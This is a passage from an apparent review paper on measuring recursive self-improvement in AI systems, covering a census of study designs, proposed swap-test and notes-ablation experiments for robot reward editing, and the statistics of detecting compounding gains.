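Of the 90 studies in the main census, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of those report a comparison relevant to the claim. An independent reader who had not seen the original codes classified the comparisons. The researchers then applied one stricter rule, which required everything except the improver to be identical at the start.

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
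| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Same start, but no statement that the budgets matched | 3 |
| Evolving improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The nine others include studies that froze an evaluator instead of the improver, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, and studies that compared their system with a different method. The study's own process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. But only four of the comparisons, or 15 per cent of the claims, were designed to isolate improvement in the improver, so the 22 favourable results don't show that improvers nearly always get better.

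STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four. The third compared an editor of skills before and after it had learned from experience, and the fourth compared two generations of a model that designs workflows for other agents. The later version did better in both the third and the fourth. In MASS, a system of the last kind described by Luo and colleagues, the newer generation's workflows won 64 per cent of comparisons when the same model carried out both generations' workflows. But each generation had relied on its own ability to carry out and judge workflows while designing them, so better design may not fully explain the result.

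The count depends on some fine judgements. Before the researchers resolved their differences, the two readings matched on the type of comparison for 81 per cent of the works. Half of the disagreements were only about whether a paper had stated that its budgets matched. Counting all three studies with unstated budgets would raise the total to only seven of 26.

SpecRSI trains its improver on records of completed searches. Starting from the same system, the updated improver gained 6.9 percentage points and the original gained 5.7. Luo and colleagues note that some of the training conditions had unequal costs, and a modest difference in spending could explain a lead of only 1.2 points.

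### Could the improved improver do it again?

A swap test shows that one improver is better than another, but not why. If engineers gave the later improver a stronger language model, it would probably win even if the loop had contributed nothing. Luo and colleagues propose two further comparisons for robots that would trace an advantage to what the improver had learned.

Their example is the robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. Here the improver is a program that edits the reward function used in training, and its knowledge is a set of notes on which past edits worked and why. The experiment gives the improver a new kind of failure that appears nowhere in its notes. It writes a reward function, a fresh robot trains with it, and an evaluator outside the improver's control scores the robot. The first comparison runs the same improver with and without its notes. If Q₀ is the trained robot's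 score without the notes and Q₁ its score with them, the notes have made the improver better when

Q₁ > Q₀.

The language model, tools and budget are the same on both sides, so a stronger model can't explain the result.

The second comparison tests whether the improved improver can improve itself. It receives a new set of repair records and revises its own way of working, once with its notes available and once without them. This produces two new improvers, and each writes a reward function for another fresh robot. Call the resulting scores Q₂ with the notes and C₂ without them. The improver passes if Q₂ is higher than both Q₁ and C₂. Some invented scores show what each condition rules out:

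| Case | Q₁ (before the revision) | C₂ (revised without notes) | Q₂ (revised with notes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62 | 66 | Passes |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 60 | Fails, because the revision gained nothing |
| 3 | 60 | 66 | 66 | Fails, because the notes made no difference |

In the third case the improver got better, but only because of the new records. Its earlier experience added nothing. Progress of that kind could continue as long as new records arrived. Luo and colleagues would not count it as recursive, because what the improver learned in one round did not help it revise itself in the next.

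These comparisons are hard to run when the improver keeps its knowledge in its weights. Researchers can delete a file of notes without changing anything else, but restoring old weights also restores the old improver. The second comparison needs the same improver on both sides, and Luo and colleagues say this case needs a different experimental design.

The experiment also requires a lot of robot practice. One repetition needs four trained robots, and at 300 practice attempts each, the number allowed in one existing study, that makes 1,200 attempts, not counting the final evaluation, resets or wear on the machines. Luo and colleagues found no physical study that isolates either effect. HARBOR, a system that designs training for simulated robots, once used its accumulated experience to redesign a reward in 30 minutes, compared with four hours before, but the task was the same both times. A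 separate test removed that experience, but it also removed templates, references and heuristics, so it doesn't show how much the lessons HARBOR had gathered itself contributed. PhysEvo lets an agent revise its own diagnostic tools as well as a robot's skills, but nobody has tested the agent with those tools frozen.

Such controls are much easier to run in software, because a test suite can evaluate a candidate in minutes and a copy of a program doesn't wear out. The fixed-editor run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the fixed meta agent in Hyperagents come closest to the second comparison. Both suggest that letting the improver change is worthwhile, but neither had the same improver revise itself with and without what it had learned.

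### Repeated swap tests

Compounding is a stronger claim still, because it requires the improver gains themselves to grow. A single swap test compares two improvers and gives one improver gain, so it can't show a trend. A researcher would need at least three successive improvers, and preferably more, all working from the same set of starting systems. Two invented series show the difference:

| | Original improver | First update | Second update | Third update |
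|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained, series A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Points gained, series B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

In series A, the improver gains 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points in successive updates, so the updates are compounding. In series B, every update is still an improvement, but the gains shrink from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.3. A swap test of the first update alone would give the same result for both series.

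All the improvers have to start from the same systems. Testing each pair at the point the loop had reached would bring back the problem of states A and B, because one improver's advantage over another can also depend on the system they start from. The researcher should also report the total resources used for each update. If a third update adds two points but takes ten times as much computation to find, that suggests a fourth will be hard to find.

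Growth in improver gain is also harder to detect than the gain itself. If each average in the table has a standard error of e, the difference between two averages has a standard error of e√2, and the difference between two successive improver gains has a standard error of e√6. Reaching the same precision therefore takes three times as many runs per improver. With the spread assumed for AIDE², detecting a change of 0.01 in improver gain would take about 47 runs for each of three improvers, or 141 in all.

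Two studies in the census include the start of such a series. Ishibashi and colleagues applied the improvers from three successive rounds to the same starting model. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper separate from the Darwin Gödel Machine, applied five successive meta agents to the same task agent. Both groups report that the later improvers did better. Neither group says that the budgets matched, so the later improvers may have done better partly because they used more computation.
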